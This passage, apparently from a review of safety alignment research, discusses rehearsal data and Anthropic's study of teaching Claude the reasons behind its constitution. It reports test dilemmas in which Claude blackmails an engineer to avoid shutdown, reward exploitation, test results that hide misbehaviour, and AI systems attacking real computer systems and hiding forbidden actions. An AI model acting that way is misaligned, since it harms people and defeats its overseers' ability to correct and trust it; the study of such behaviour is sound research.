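*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier findings that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when all the new data are harmless. It also notes that researchers developed rehearsal mainly to preserve a model's skills at particular tasks. Good results for skills therefore don't show that rehearsal protects values such as candour.

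Rehearsal protects only what the old examples cover. This may be why adding safety data did little to stop the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues from encouraging harmful habits. A developer who wants a model to stay candid about gambling probably needs to include examples of that candour in the rehearsal data.

The old examples also have to be good. OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5, and reusing those answers would have strengthened the model's habit of mentioning them. In one of the few tests over many updates, Kongsilp's shopping model was retrained on recent examples in every run, but it still collapsed when a poor judge let many failures into the training data. Examples that people checked before the updates began would be safer to reuse than the model's own recent work, although developers would have to revise them whenever the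 standard changed.

### Teaching the reasons behind a standard

A behaviour specification can't describe every case an assistant will meet, so developers need training that carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether teaching a model the reasons for its standard helps. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution.

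The researchers' main tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests.

| Further training | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 | 15% |
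| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | 30 | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the assistant refusing to do wrong in a situation much like the test. The researchers produced the better examples in the third row by giving the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removing those instructions before training. The model then learned from answers that reached the right decision and also weighed the ethical issues. Differences in the number of examples don't explain the improvement, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

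The advice examples were the most efficient. In these, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude helps the user think it through. Claude itself faces no dilemma in these examples, so good test results are less likely to come from memorising similar cases. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, where training on the test-like dilemmas helped much less.

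The improvement depended on careful editing. Claude wrote a first answer to each request for advice, then reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no further training. Reasons alone may not explain the improvement, because the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

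Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the rate of blackmail in the test fell from 65% to 19%.

If a model will be updated many times, it matters whether such gains last. The researchers gave further reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage and continued to improve. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. A harder test would reward the model for users' approval and measure whether training on the reasons for candour made it any slower to flatter. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

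Training on cases that closely resemble a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

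Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement by a research team at the same company, not an experimental result. It is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. But Anthropic had used Kutasov and colleagues' methods on every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Lindsey still lists attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems. The methods may have prevented worse misbehaviour, but they did not keep the models to the standard in every new situation.
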